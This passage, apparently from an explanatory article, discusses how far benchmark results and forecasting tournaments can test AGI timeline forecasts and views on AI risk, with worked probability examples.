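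Results can also test the inputs to a timeline. If time horizons grow faster than a forecaster expected, a forecast that extrapolates from them should move earlier. This applies only to people who think the benchmark is informative about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later (averages of −0.014 and +0.059, where higher is better, a difference that was not statistically significant). Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree by decades about AGI partly because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean. If two such people make the same forecast for next year, the result can't favour one over the other.

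Even when the short-timeline and long-timeline views make different forecasts, the evidence adds up slowly. Suppose someone gives the short-timeline view a 10% chance of being right, and a certain benchmark result is twice as likely under that view as under the long-timeline view. Seeing the result raises the 10% to 18%. Reaching 50% takes more than three such independent results.

The results are even weaker evidence about the dangers of AI. In the institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, including human extinction, so finding out who was better at forecasting maths scores can't settle the argument about those dangers.

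Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. If forecasts of early AGI attract investment that brings AGI sooner, a correct date won't prove that the original reasoning was sound.

One of the tournament's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes close to testing an AGI forecast directly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%), and the two groups can still disagree about the years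 after 2030.
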